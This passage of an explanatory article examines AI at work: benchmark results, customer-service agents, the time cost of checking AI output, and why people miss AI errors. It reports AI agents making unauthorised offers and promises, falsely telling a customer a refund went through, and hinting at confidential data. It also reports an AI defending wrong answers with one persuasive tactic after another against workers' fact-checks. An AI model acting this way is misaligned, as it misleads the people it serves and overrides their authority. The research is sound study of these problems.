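|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (best) | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
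| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.3% | 32.0% | 10.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (worst) | 13.7% | 28.0% | 3.0% |

The scores would be higher on a random sample of office days, because the researchers chose 100 tasks that at least one of four models had failed, out of 3,354 that AI agents had generated. An attempt also passes only if it meets every requirement, which makes small weaknesses look large. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 68% of single attempts but met about 92% of the individual requirements.

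The agents met 92.8% of the technical requirements, such as correct figures, which an agent can satisfy alone with what it already has. They met 76.3% of the requirements that depended on other people and 61.3% of those about keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly. Agents often hinted at information while refusing to reveal it. More reasoning reduced failures to act when they should have by 30%, but reduced actions they should have avoided by only 10%.

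Some of these failures reflect a model's judgement rather than carelessness. The researchers asked five models to read transcripts, without the list of requirements, and judge whether the agent had handled the day well. All five approved of the two days on which GPT-6.2 Astra made the unauthorised offer. Fable 5.2 noticed the offer and defended it on the grounds that "the slot is hers to schedule". A user who asks such a model to check its own work is unlikely to learn of this kind of mistake.

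The researchers also had business and finance professionals do the job. In the main experiment, 21 people each did the same eight tasks, using an assistant based on GPT-6 Astra for half of the tasks.

| Who did the work | Requirements met | Days with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 39.6% | 6.2% |
| People with the assistant | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 70.0% | 8.6% |
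| GPT-6.2 Astra alone | 79.1% | 54.0% |

The assistant raised the share of requirements that people met by about 20 percentage points. The scores for people are certainly too low, because the participants were new to the company and the clock ran eight times faster than normal. Even so, people with the assistant completed nearly three times as many perfect days as GPT-6 Astra did alone, although they met fewer requirements overall. Perhaps the assistant did more of the routine work while the people stopped it from overstepping. But the sample is small, and the researchers had picked tasks on which models fail mostly through poor judgement. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra did better alone than people did with its predecessor's help.

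### Customer service with and without a person in charge

Customer service provided some of the first good evidence that AI helps at work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 support workers at a software company as it introduced an assistant based on a GPT model. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved about 14% more problems per hour. Novices and less skilled workers gained the most, about 34%, while the most experienced gained very little.

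Customers were more positive in their messages and asked for a manager less often, so the gains didn't come from rushing people off the chat. The researchers think the assistant had learned from the company's best workers and passed their methods on to everyone else. That would explain why the best workers gained so little. The later published version of the study found a small drop in the quality of the best workers' work. The conditions were close to ideal for AI, with many similar problems, a record of good answers to learn from, and a person who read every suggestion before a customer did.

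Companies have since removed that person from many conversations. The payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, doing the work of 700 people, and that customers were just as satisfied. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost, quality had suffered, and it was recruiting people again. Klarna kept the assistant. Both accounts come from the company, and independent field studies of unattended agents are scarce.

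The best-known failures involve AI agents that misstated a policy. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, though the airline's rules didn't allow this. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay him about C$800 and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That chatbot predated ChatGPT, but a similar error occurred in April 2025, when the support agent for Cursor, an AI code editor, told users who kept getting logged out that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. No such policy existed, and some users cancelled before the company corrected the mistake.

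In each case the agent made an unauthorised statement on the company's behalf. CoworkerBench's agents did the same when they promised airtime or falsely told a customer that a refund had gone through. An unattended agent sends such statements directly to the customer, whereas a support worker using an AI assistant has a chance to delete them first.

Current agents do very well when the problem is technical. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on Tau2-bench Telecom, a phone support simulation in which the agent guides a customer through fixing a faulty connection, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5*. The same model solved about 80% of the Princeton study's airline tasks. The two tests used different setups, but the gap in scores fits the pattern in CoworkerBench. A working connection shows that the phone problem is solved, but a refund can go through without error and still break the airline's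 rules. Even with a 98% success rate, an agent handling 10,000 such calls a day would leave 200 customers without a solution.

### Whether users can tell which tasks will go wrong

In the consulting experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, GPT-4 helped with tasks such as inventing and marketing a new product. The researchers also set a task they expected GPT-4 to get wrong, in which consultants recommended which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes that changed how they should read the numbers. About 84% of consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had some training in using it. Consultants with GPT-4 wrote more persuasive recommendations, even when the recommendations were wrong.

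The brand task would not have looked especially hard for AI to a consultant in 2023, and the usual signs of difficulty are still unreliable. A task's length is a poor guide to whether AI can do it, at least for the varied projects in the Remote Labor Index. Users are more likely to predict failures if they consider what kind of mistake is possible. A model is more likely to get the figures in a schedule right than to identify that it needs permission to send the schedule.

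Experience with one model is only moderately useful for predicting how another will perform. Barres and colleagues compared which tasks each model passed. If all models found the same tasks hard, their results would have a correlation of 1, but the average correlation between pairs of models was 0.37 after the researchers corrected for chance. How well a particular model suited a particular task explained more of the variation in results than how hard the task was or how strong the model was overall. Someone who has spent several months learning what one system can do would have to relearn much of it after switching to another.

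The most direct way to find out whether a system can be trusted is to try it on a few real tasks and look closely at the results. That works only if users can judge the results, but the professionals in CoworkerBench overestimated how well they had done in their day's work by an average of 27 percentage points, and their estimates had no relation to their actual scores.

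## What checking costs, and when AI still saves time

People who can't trust their first impression of a result have to check it, and checking can take as much time as AI saved. In an article that the Kansas Press Association republished, Feigh calls this the verification burden, a term she links to a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems. Frey, in Social Europe, subtracts checking time from the time saved on drafting. A full account would also include the work of repairing the errors that a check finds and the harm from the errors it misses.

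### The break-even sum

Using AI pays when

$$P + V + e\,c\,R + e\,(1-c)\,L \;<\; H + q\,L$$

On the left, $P$ is the time spent writing the prompt and $V$ is the time spent checking the output. The output contains an error with probability $e$, the check catches a share $c$ of errors, and repairing a caught error takes time $R$. $L$ is the loss from an error that the check misses, converted into time. On the right, $H$ is the time the work takes by hand, and $q$ is the probability that the person's own finished work contains an error with the same loss.

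Suppose a client report takes 60 minutes by hand, and leave the writer's own errors aside for now. Prompting takes 5 minutes and checking takes 15. One AI draft in five contains an error. The check catches 80% of these errors, and each takes 30 minutes to repair. An error that reaches the client costs 200 minutes of apologies and rework. On average, a checked report then costs

$$5 + 15 + (0.2 \times 0.8 \times 30) + (0.2 \times 0.2 \times 200) = 32.8 \text{ minutes}$$

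Sending the report unchecked costs 5 + 0.2 × 200, or 45 minutes. AI saves time either way, but it saves more with the check. Changing one number at a time can reverse either conclusion:

| | By hand | AI, checked | AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 32.8 | 45 |
| A missed error costs 2,000 minutes | 60 | 104.8 | 405 |
| Only 1% of drafts contain an error | 60 | 20.6 | 7 |
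| The check catches half the errors | 60 | 43 | 45 |

A check is worth doing when $V$ is less than $e\,c\,(L-R)$. In the original example, any check shorter than about 27 minutes is worth doing. If only 1% of drafts contain an error, the limit falls to less than a minute and a half, so sending the report unread makes sense. At the original error rate, a 15-minute check that catches only half the errors saves a net two minutes on average.

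When a missed error leads to 2,000 minutes of lost time, using AI with a check takes longer overall than writing by hand, because 4% of the checked reports still reach the client with an error. But this assumes that people who write reports by hand never make mistakes. If more than about 2.2% of their reports contained an equally serious error, AI with a check would save time again. The more time an error wastes, the less the time spent on the work matters, and the better method is whichever lets fewer errors through. Human error rates therefore matter to the comparison, and about 6% of citations in court filings were defective even before ChatGPT.

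The checking time is often the hardest number to estimate. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), in scientific research it depends on how new the result is, what evidence is available, how much the researcher knows, and what happens if the result is wrong. The length of the output is a poor guide. Checking one sentence about what a court decided may require reading a forty-page ruling, while a program can compare two long spreadsheets in seconds. Checks also take time when nothing is wrong, and in the original example 84% of them find no error.

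Some people feel obliged to check everything. An engineer quoted in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) was accountable for the AI's output and so said, "I need to look through the result line by line." For someone in that position, $V$ may be almost as large as $H$, especially if writing the code would have been quick.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

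METR ran the best-known trial of whether AI saves time once the job is properly finished. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to list real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included making any changes required by a colleague's review.

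The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Checking explains only part of this slowdown. Feigh describes the result as completion times rising once they included a verification step, but the trial had no separate step of that kind. Becker and colleagues labelled what the programmers were doing in 84 hours of usable screen recordings and found that they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. That is about 11 of the 119 minutes, so the task would have taken about 108 minutes without any checking. The programmers also spent time writing prompts and waiting, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so much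 of that time produced nothing they could use.

They were also unusually fast without AI, because they knew their projects so well. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. In the sum, $H$ was small and $e$ was large, which is about the worst combination for AI. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

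In August 2025, METR started a larger experiment with newer tools. It included ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks between them. These are the estimates that METR (2026) published in February, with the range of uncertainty around each:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
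| New programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer ranges include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time. But the experiment probably missed the largest gains. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

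METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. The original slowdown is good evidence about early-2025 tools on familiar projects, but a poor guide to what a programmer would experience with late-2026 models.

Another METR analysis produced much larger estimates of speedup by looking only at tasks people had chosen to do with AI. Seven of METR's technical staff supplied 5,305 transcripts of their work with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. By this measure, the seven worked 1.5 to 13 times faster with AI.

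The analyst who produced those figures considers them a rough upper limit. People use AI where they expect it to help, and they do some tasks only because AI makes them easy. Someone who codes four times faster for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets only two and a half times as much done overall. The analysis also misses some of the checking, because a ten-minute period counted as work only if the person typed a message during it. Half an hour spent just reading the agent's code would mostly go uncounted.

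### What workers say they save and lose

Surveys cover far more jobs than these trials do, but they rely on people's own estimates of the time they save, and participants in METR's original trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Most of the surveys' sponsors also sell something the results help promote.

Workday's *Beyond Productivity* is the source of the widely repeated claim that nearly 40% of the time AI saves goes on fixing its output. Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 people for Workday in November 2025, all at companies with at least $100 million in revenue. Respondents estimated how much time AI saved them each week, and how much time they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output they had received from other people. The total time spent on these fixes was 37% of the total time saved.

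The 37% is therefore closer to the time AI users take from their colleagues, not the time they spend checking their own results. Their own checking takes additional time, unless they had already subtracted it from the time they said they saved. Even so, for every ten hours saved, more than six remain after the rework.

Workday sells software for managing staff and finances, and the result suits its marketing. BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output* quotes a Workday executive contrasting the company's products with AI tools that leave users to "fact-check every answer on their own." Workday also reports that human resources staff made up 38% of the people with the most rework. This may partly reflect how many HR staff took the survey, which its notes on method don't give. But Workday's explanation is that errors in pay or hiring decisions are costly,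 whereas IT staff often use AI to explore ideas, where a rough answer is good enough. This is plausible and fits the break-even sum.

Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* reports that workers saved about 11 hours a week with AI but spent more than six hours "botsitting", which includes checking answers, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. More than a third of AI sessions failed outright, so the worker had to start again or substantially rework the result. These figures come from the Work AI Institute, which is sponsored by the workplace search company Glean and surveyed 6,000 people who work with computers in the US, Britain and Australia.

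Paul Leonardi, one of the researchers, attributes part of the problem to the time people spend finding the right files and background information for the AI. Glean's product helps companies find this material. The sample also consists of heavy users. The institute found that botsitting takes up 37% of their time with AI, which implies that they use it at least 16 hours a week. American workers as a whole average roughly two and a half hours, assuming a 40-hour week.

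The least favourable figures come from a survey for Foxit, which sells document software. IT Brief New Zealand reports that executives saved 4.6 hours a week and spent 4 hours 20 minutes checking AI output, a net gain of 16 minutes. Other staff saved 3.6 hours and spent 3 hours 50 minutes checking, a net loss of 14 minutes. Yet 79% of those staff said AI made them more productive. Many may have already subtracted checking time when they estimated their savings, in which case the net figures count it twice. They may also value AI for reasons other than speed.

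In a survey by Lazer and colleagues at Northeastern University, who had no AI product to sell, about three-quarters of the workers who used AI at least monthly said it saved them an hour or more a week. The share was 83% among users whose employers had trained them and 67% among the rest, though employers may train people in the jobs where AI helps most. The survey didn't measure time lost to checking or rework. Some of the saved time also goes into extra work for the employer. At workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66% of workers said their employer now expected more of them.

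### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Scientists need to know whether a result is true before they build on it, so checking could take up most of the time AI saves them. In September, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI in Science* that AI saved scientists nearly seven hours a week, based on a survey of 637 scientists in the US and Britain. But that average covers only those who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), so it leaves out anyone who saved no time or lost time.

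Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters. Codreanu works for Google, which sells AI to scientists, and the respondents came from online panels that may have included too many frequent AI users. Still, these results suggest that most scientists who save time with AI keep much of that time after checking.

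The surveys disagree partly because they count different things:

| Survey | What it counts as a cost | Cost as a share of time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Workday | Fixing poor AI work received from others | 37% |
| Glean | Checking, fixing and rerunning prompts | More than half |
| Foxit, executives | Checking AI output | 94% |
| Foxit, other staff | Checking AI output | 106% |
| Codreanu and colleagues | Checking AI output | More than a quarter, for 46% of those who saved time |

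OpenAI's data on what scientists do avoids some of the problems with self-reports. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. They may also have checked output in ways that the messages don't record, such as reading a paper or repeating a calculation elsewhere.

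For many scientists, the slowest part of the work now comes after the steps where they use AI. In the Google survey, 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as collecting data and running experiments, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu notes that formal rules can settle whether a mathematical proof is right, but a laboratory has to make a protein and test it in a living system to confirm what it does. A researcher might save a day by having AI suggest 50 proteins instead of five, but the laboratory may still be able to test only five that month. The saved day brings results sooner only if the researcher can use it to run more tests, though AI could still help by suggesting better candidates.

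### Who pays for the checking

The break-even sum adds up costs as if one person paid them all. In practice, the person who decides whether to check may not be the one who pays for a missed error. Suppose the writer of the client report never has to deal with its mistakes, which fall on a colleague:

| | Cost to the writer | Cost to the colleague | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, checked | 24.8 | 8 | 32.8 |
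| AI, unchecked | 5 | 40 | 45 |

Checking saves the two of them about 12 minutes overall, but it adds nearly 20 minutes to the writer's work. A writer who considers only their own time will skip it and truthfully report that AI cut an hour's work to five minutes.

*AI Debt* compares unchecked output to a loan that one person takes out and another often repays. It recommends that organisations measure the time saved across a whole piece of work, not just by the person who used AI. Adding up individual savings would count the 55 minutes that the report's writer saves but miss the 40 that the colleague loses.

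Researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, surveyed 1,150 workers about "workslop", their term for AI-generated work that looks good but does little to advance the task. According to *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, published by the University of Melbourne, 40% had received some from colleagues in the previous month. Each case took nearly two hours to resolve. The researchers put the cost at $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees. That is $75 per employee per month, or about two hours' pay at average American wages.

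Poor AI work also damages working relationships. 404 Media's *AI 'Workslop' Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* reports that recipients thought less of the sender's creativity, ability and reliability. These findings depend on recipients correctly recognising AI work, and some may have blamed AI for ordinary bad work. BetterUp also has an interest in showing that colleagues work together badly. But the basic problem is plausible because, as Fahn and Li argue, polish is no longer evidence of effort, and recipients may have to read most of a document before discovering that it has no substance.

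Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports that 40% of workslop passed between peers, 18% went from staff to their managers and 16% went from managers to their teams. Staff may find it especially hard to send work back to their own manager.

In software, AI-generated code often makes more work for whoever reviews it. The Work AI Institute describes a junior engineer, Robin, who pasted in thousands of lines of AI-generated code. Part of it was broken, and a senior engineer who was already behind on a deadline had to untangle it while Robin struggled to explain what it did. In the same survey, 41% of workers admitted that they sometimes delivered AI work they couldn't explain. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that by May, Faros had data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs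 per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output.

Deadlines make people more likely to leave the checking to someone else. In the programming competitions that *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) studied, participants said they preferred to review AI's code in small pieces, but under pressure they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. Some also lacked the knowledge to judge the code, so more time wouldn't have helped them. Competition code may only need to work for the final presentation, but at a company someone else will have to maintain it for years.

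Unchecked work can do further damage once it enters a company's files. The Next Web (2026) describes two *Harvard Business Review* articles from June on "knowledge decay", in which poor AI output corrupts the information that later decisions rely on. Suppose a summary of the supply contract gives the notice period as 30 days instead of 60. On the first day, one colleague can correct it in a minute. A year later, the error may have spread to a budget, a calendar and three other reports, and people may not remember where the number came from. The loss $L$ in the sum therefore tends to grow the longer an error goes unnoticed.

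Penalties can shift some of the burden back to the person who skipped the check. When a court fines a lawyer for citing an invented case, the lawyer has a reason to consider the harm to others. A company can get a similar effect with less effort by letting people send back work that its author can't explain, before they spend two hours repairing it.

Checking something once, before it reaches many people, can also save a lot of time. If 200 students each spend 15 minutes checking the same AI-written study notes, that takes 50 hours in total. A lecturer might do it in two hours, and probably better. *Verified, not generated* (2026), which examines study materials in a university course, adds that leaving the checking to students is hardest on those already behind. They know least about the subject, so they are least able to spot mistakes, and students with paid jobs or long commutes have less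 time to look for them.

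## Whether people catch the errors

Checking AI output helps only if people do it and find the errors. Many surveys cover how often workers say they check, but fewer studies measure how well they do it. Two recent studies found that people often go along with a system when it is wrong.

### What workers say they do

Headlines about the surveys contradict each other. According to the headline of Cawley's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (2026), "barely any workers" verify AI output, while O'Bannon's *Workplace Trust in AI* (2026) reports that 97% of American workers put human judgment first.

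Much of the conflict comes from the surveys asking different questions. The 97% is from an August survey by Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder. It counts people who turn to their own judgment or a colleague's before an AI tool, and those people could still paste in an AI summary without reading it closely. In an earlier Resume Now survey about what workers do with AI output, 40% said they review it every time and 25% most of the time. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports that the other 35% review it rarely or only occasionally, and that about half of those wait until something seems off.

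A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 66% of employees had used AI output in their work without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes because of AI. The 66% figure is compatible with Resume Now's result, though it sounds much worse, because if 40% of workers review everything, the other 60% have presumably used some output without reviewing it. The 66% also includes people who are usually careful. Someone who skips one check in fifty has an 87% chance of skipping at least one in 100 uses.

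Some of the variation is probably real. An Omni Calculator survey of more than 400 engineers and engineering students found that nearly nine in ten verify AI results before relying on them (Allwork.Space, 2026). Mistakes in engineering can injure people, so engineers have more reason to check than most office workers. Deloitte cites a finding that only half of executives regularly verify AI output when making decisions.

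Most users seem to believe in checking AI's work. HCAMag's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* describes a survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI at work, in which only 17% said it could run with minimal human involvement. But none of these surveys tested whether people could find an error, and "reviewing" a spreadsheet could mean recalculating every total or glancing at the first page.

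### How AI help changed people's answers

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how well people judge difficult material with and without AI. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowd workers on 3,957 questions. Some questions asked whether a chatbot had lied or whether a robot's plan was dangerous. Others were about facts, reasoning, or which of two replies a person had preferred. Three people answered each question in each of three conditions, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

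In one condition, people worked alone. In another, Anthropic's Sonnet gave them up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification, but did not show its confidence. In the third, Google's Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the parts where its confidence was high, and left the rest to people, who could also change Gemini's entries.

Overall accuracy hardly moved. People got 62.5% right alone, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's help. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when tested by itself, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% alone to 20.6% with its help. For Gemini, the fall was from 36.2% to 21.8%. This table converts the results into numbers per 1,000 questions:

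| | Right where the model was right | Right where the model was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, compared with Sonnet | 498 of 653 | 127 of 347 | 625 |
| People helped by Sonnet | 546 of 653 | 71 of 347 | 617 |
| People alone, compared with Gemini | 493 of 634 | 132 of 366 | 625 |
| People helped by Gemini | 565 of 634 | 80 of 366 | 645 |

With Sonnet's help, people gained 48 right answers where the model was right and lost 56 where it was wrong, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. In general, if the model is right on a share $a$ of the questions, and people are right on a share $q_1$ of those and $q_0$ of the rest, their overall accuracy is

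$$a\,q_1 + (1-a)\,q_0$$

For someone checking a model's work, $q_0$, the person's accuracy where the model is wrong, matters most, because those are the only answers a person can correct. Sonnet's help lowered $q_0$ by 16 percentage points and raised $q_1$, the person's accuracy where the model is right, by 7. Because Sonnet was right on about two-thirds of the questions, the two changes nearly cancelled out in overall accuracy, and a company that measured only overall accuracy would have missed the drop in $q_0$.

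The effects varied a lot by subject. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is fair to treat groups of people differently. Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy by 26 points on a set of factual questions, perhaps because the assistant couldn't search the web. When detailed plans really were unsafe, people working alone recognised the danger 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

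The study has serious limits. Shi and colleagues recruited people for each condition separately and have no record of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They tested each kind of help with only one model. Their software initially discarded 26% of the unassisted answers on one test because of formatting, but almost none of the answers given with Gemini's help. This accounted for most of Gemini's apparent benefit on that test until they fixed it. On two of the eight tests, the models they used for comparison could search the web but the assistants couldn't, so the advice people saw wasn't always the answer the researchers scored.

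The crowd workers were also not lawyers reading their own clients' contracts, and the researchers deliberately chose tests on which a model scored below 70%, so the 21% is not the share of everyday errors that users catch. But the fall was large with both kinds of help and fits older research on automation, so its direction is believable even if its exact size isn't.

If ordinary checkers did this badly, much checking wouldn't be worth the time. In the earlier example of a client report, a check that caught 80% of errors was worth doing if it took less than about 27 minutes. If it caught only 21%, the limit would be about seven minutes.

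People still had something to contribute because their errors only partly overlapped with the models' errors. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, where 1 would mean that both failed on exactly the same questions. Between Sonnet and Gemini it was 0.60, so a person was more likely than a second model to be right where the first was wrong. Choosing the right answer every time either unassisted people or Sonnet had it would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tests, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with models. Even with the best-performing selection rule for each combination, the score was on average 0.3 points lower than using either the people or the model alone, whichever was better.

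### Trust in an assistant that is always wrong

People might compensate for AI errors by learning which systems to distrust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each and answered again.

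The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. The researchers then used the fifth conversation to measure how much people still relied on it.

| | Assistant that had always been right | Assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
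| Participants didn't see the correct answers | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

People learned to tell the assistants apart only when they got feedback. The researchers regard the two assistants as equally persuasive when there is no feedback. One experiment varied both feedback and the assistant's record, and showed the same pattern. Trust tended to start high, rather than build gradually with good advice, and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

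When people did get feedback, they trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and a good record helped the AI advisers more. Arguing for the truth gave advisers little advantage, making them more persuasive only with participants who were already very confident in their own answers. Flattery was the tactic most associated with success, and people who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted best.

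Ordinary assistants don't have instructions to defend a false answer, so the 48% doesn't predict how often people believe a mistake by ChatGPT. The first experiment also used only 123 psychology students, and the researchers chose questions that people find difficult. Another 90 students averaged 47% on them, slightly worse than guessing. But people often ask AI about things they don't know, so using difficult questions is less of a weakness than it seems.

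How quickly users discover an error depends on the task. A programmer whose code crashes learns of the mistake within minutes. Someone who relies on a contract summary with the wrong notice period may not find out until the contract has renewed, and may keep using the system just as confidently for a year before then.

### Why people miss errors

Long before chatbots, psychologists studying aircraft cockpits described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some people in a flight simulation an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. This group did worse at monitoring than people without the aid. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted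 it.

With language models, persuasive text adds to the problem. In the Shi experiment, Sonnet sometimes ranked a wrong answer first when another of its candidates was right. In these cases, people picked the right candidate only 11% of the time on a lie-detection test and 16% of the time on the test about preferred replies. Picking at random would have been right at least a third of the time, since there were never more than three candidates. People couldn't see the model's ranking, so they weren't deferring to it. The model's justification for the wrong answer may have been more convincing, or people may have chosen that answer for the same reasons the model ranked it first.

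When a user challenges a mistake, the AI system may also argue back. Deloitte describes a study of "persuasion bombing", in which an AI system responded to workers' fact-checks with one persuasive tactic after another to defend its original answer.

Feigh's comparison of checking with airport security has some experimental support. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images similar to luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. This evidence is indirect, because reading a report is different from scanning luggage. Rarity also can't explain the results of Shi and colleagues, whose models were wrong on about a third of the questions. In everyday use, where a good model makes far fewer mistakes, boredom would probably make people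 miss an even larger share of them.

People also anchor on the first answer they see. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts of each task to the person, but on the test about cultures it filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. People who might have worked out their own answers mostly reviewed Gemini's instead. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Xu and others, which found that people shown a model's answers relied on them too much when the model's confidence was lowest.

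*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), an experiment on what people learn from an AI system's probabilities, cites evidence that working with AI similarly moves people's confidence in themselves towards the AI's average confidence. This made confidence less accurate for the majority, who were already overconfident.

Finally, many users don't know enough to judge the answer. This would explain why truth helped the advisers only with confident participants, who presumably had some knowledge to check the argument against. Professional experience doesn't fully solve this. The professionals in CoworkerBench misjudged even their own work, and Deloitte cites research suggesting that long use of AI makes professionals less confident about challenging it.

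### What helps people catch more

Of these remedies, feedback has the strongest recent evidence, but it requires someone to know the right answer. Users can give themselves feedback by regularly asking a system questions in their own field that they can already answer, and recording how often it is wrong. The record would be useful mainly for similar questions, since performance varies widely between tasks.

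Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people making decisions about low-carbohydrate meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click to see it. These designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations from the AI did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason not to adopt them. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy demanding thought, though these people may need them least.

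The trust experiments suggest that answering first gives only partial protection. Everyone answered and rated their confidence before the conversation, yet a wrong assistant still changed many people's minds. Answering first may work better against a brief suggestion than against five minutes of argument. It also takes time. Deciding whether to approve a refund before reading the AI's recommendation might take a minute, but listing a contract's deadlines before reading the AI's list would mean doing the whole job by hand.

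Users can check with less effort by looking at the AI's evidence without its conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Jain and others in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the search results and evidence it had found but not its verdict. For the supply contract, a user could ask for every clause that mentions a date or notice period and work out the deadlines from those. The user would still miss any clause the system left out.

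Slowing people down isn't enough by itself. In the Shi study, people took much longer under some conditions but weren't consistently more accurate.

Showing a system's uncertainty might teach people to be more cautious. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, 300 novices judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed a type associated with cancer. They practised with an image classifier that was right 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. Another saw probabilities that matched its accuracy, and a third saw only its verdicts.

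When everyone later worked without the AI, only the first group had become better calibrated. Its calibration error, on a scale where 0 is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Seeing cautious probabilities made people less certain, but there was little sign that it made them better at recognising cancerous cells, since their accuracy rose no more than the other groups' did. The classifier was not a language model, so it is unclear whether a chatbot that expresses more doubt would have the same effect.

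It isn't clear that training helps people catch AI errors. In the Melbourne study, employees with AI training were more likely to trust AI at work, and in the Boston Consulting Group experiment, people with some training did worse than those without it on the task that GPT-4 got wrong. Courses on getting more out of AI may not teach people when to doubt it. Training with examples of plausible mistakes might work better, especially if people find out afterwards which ones they missed.

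### When the checker is wrong

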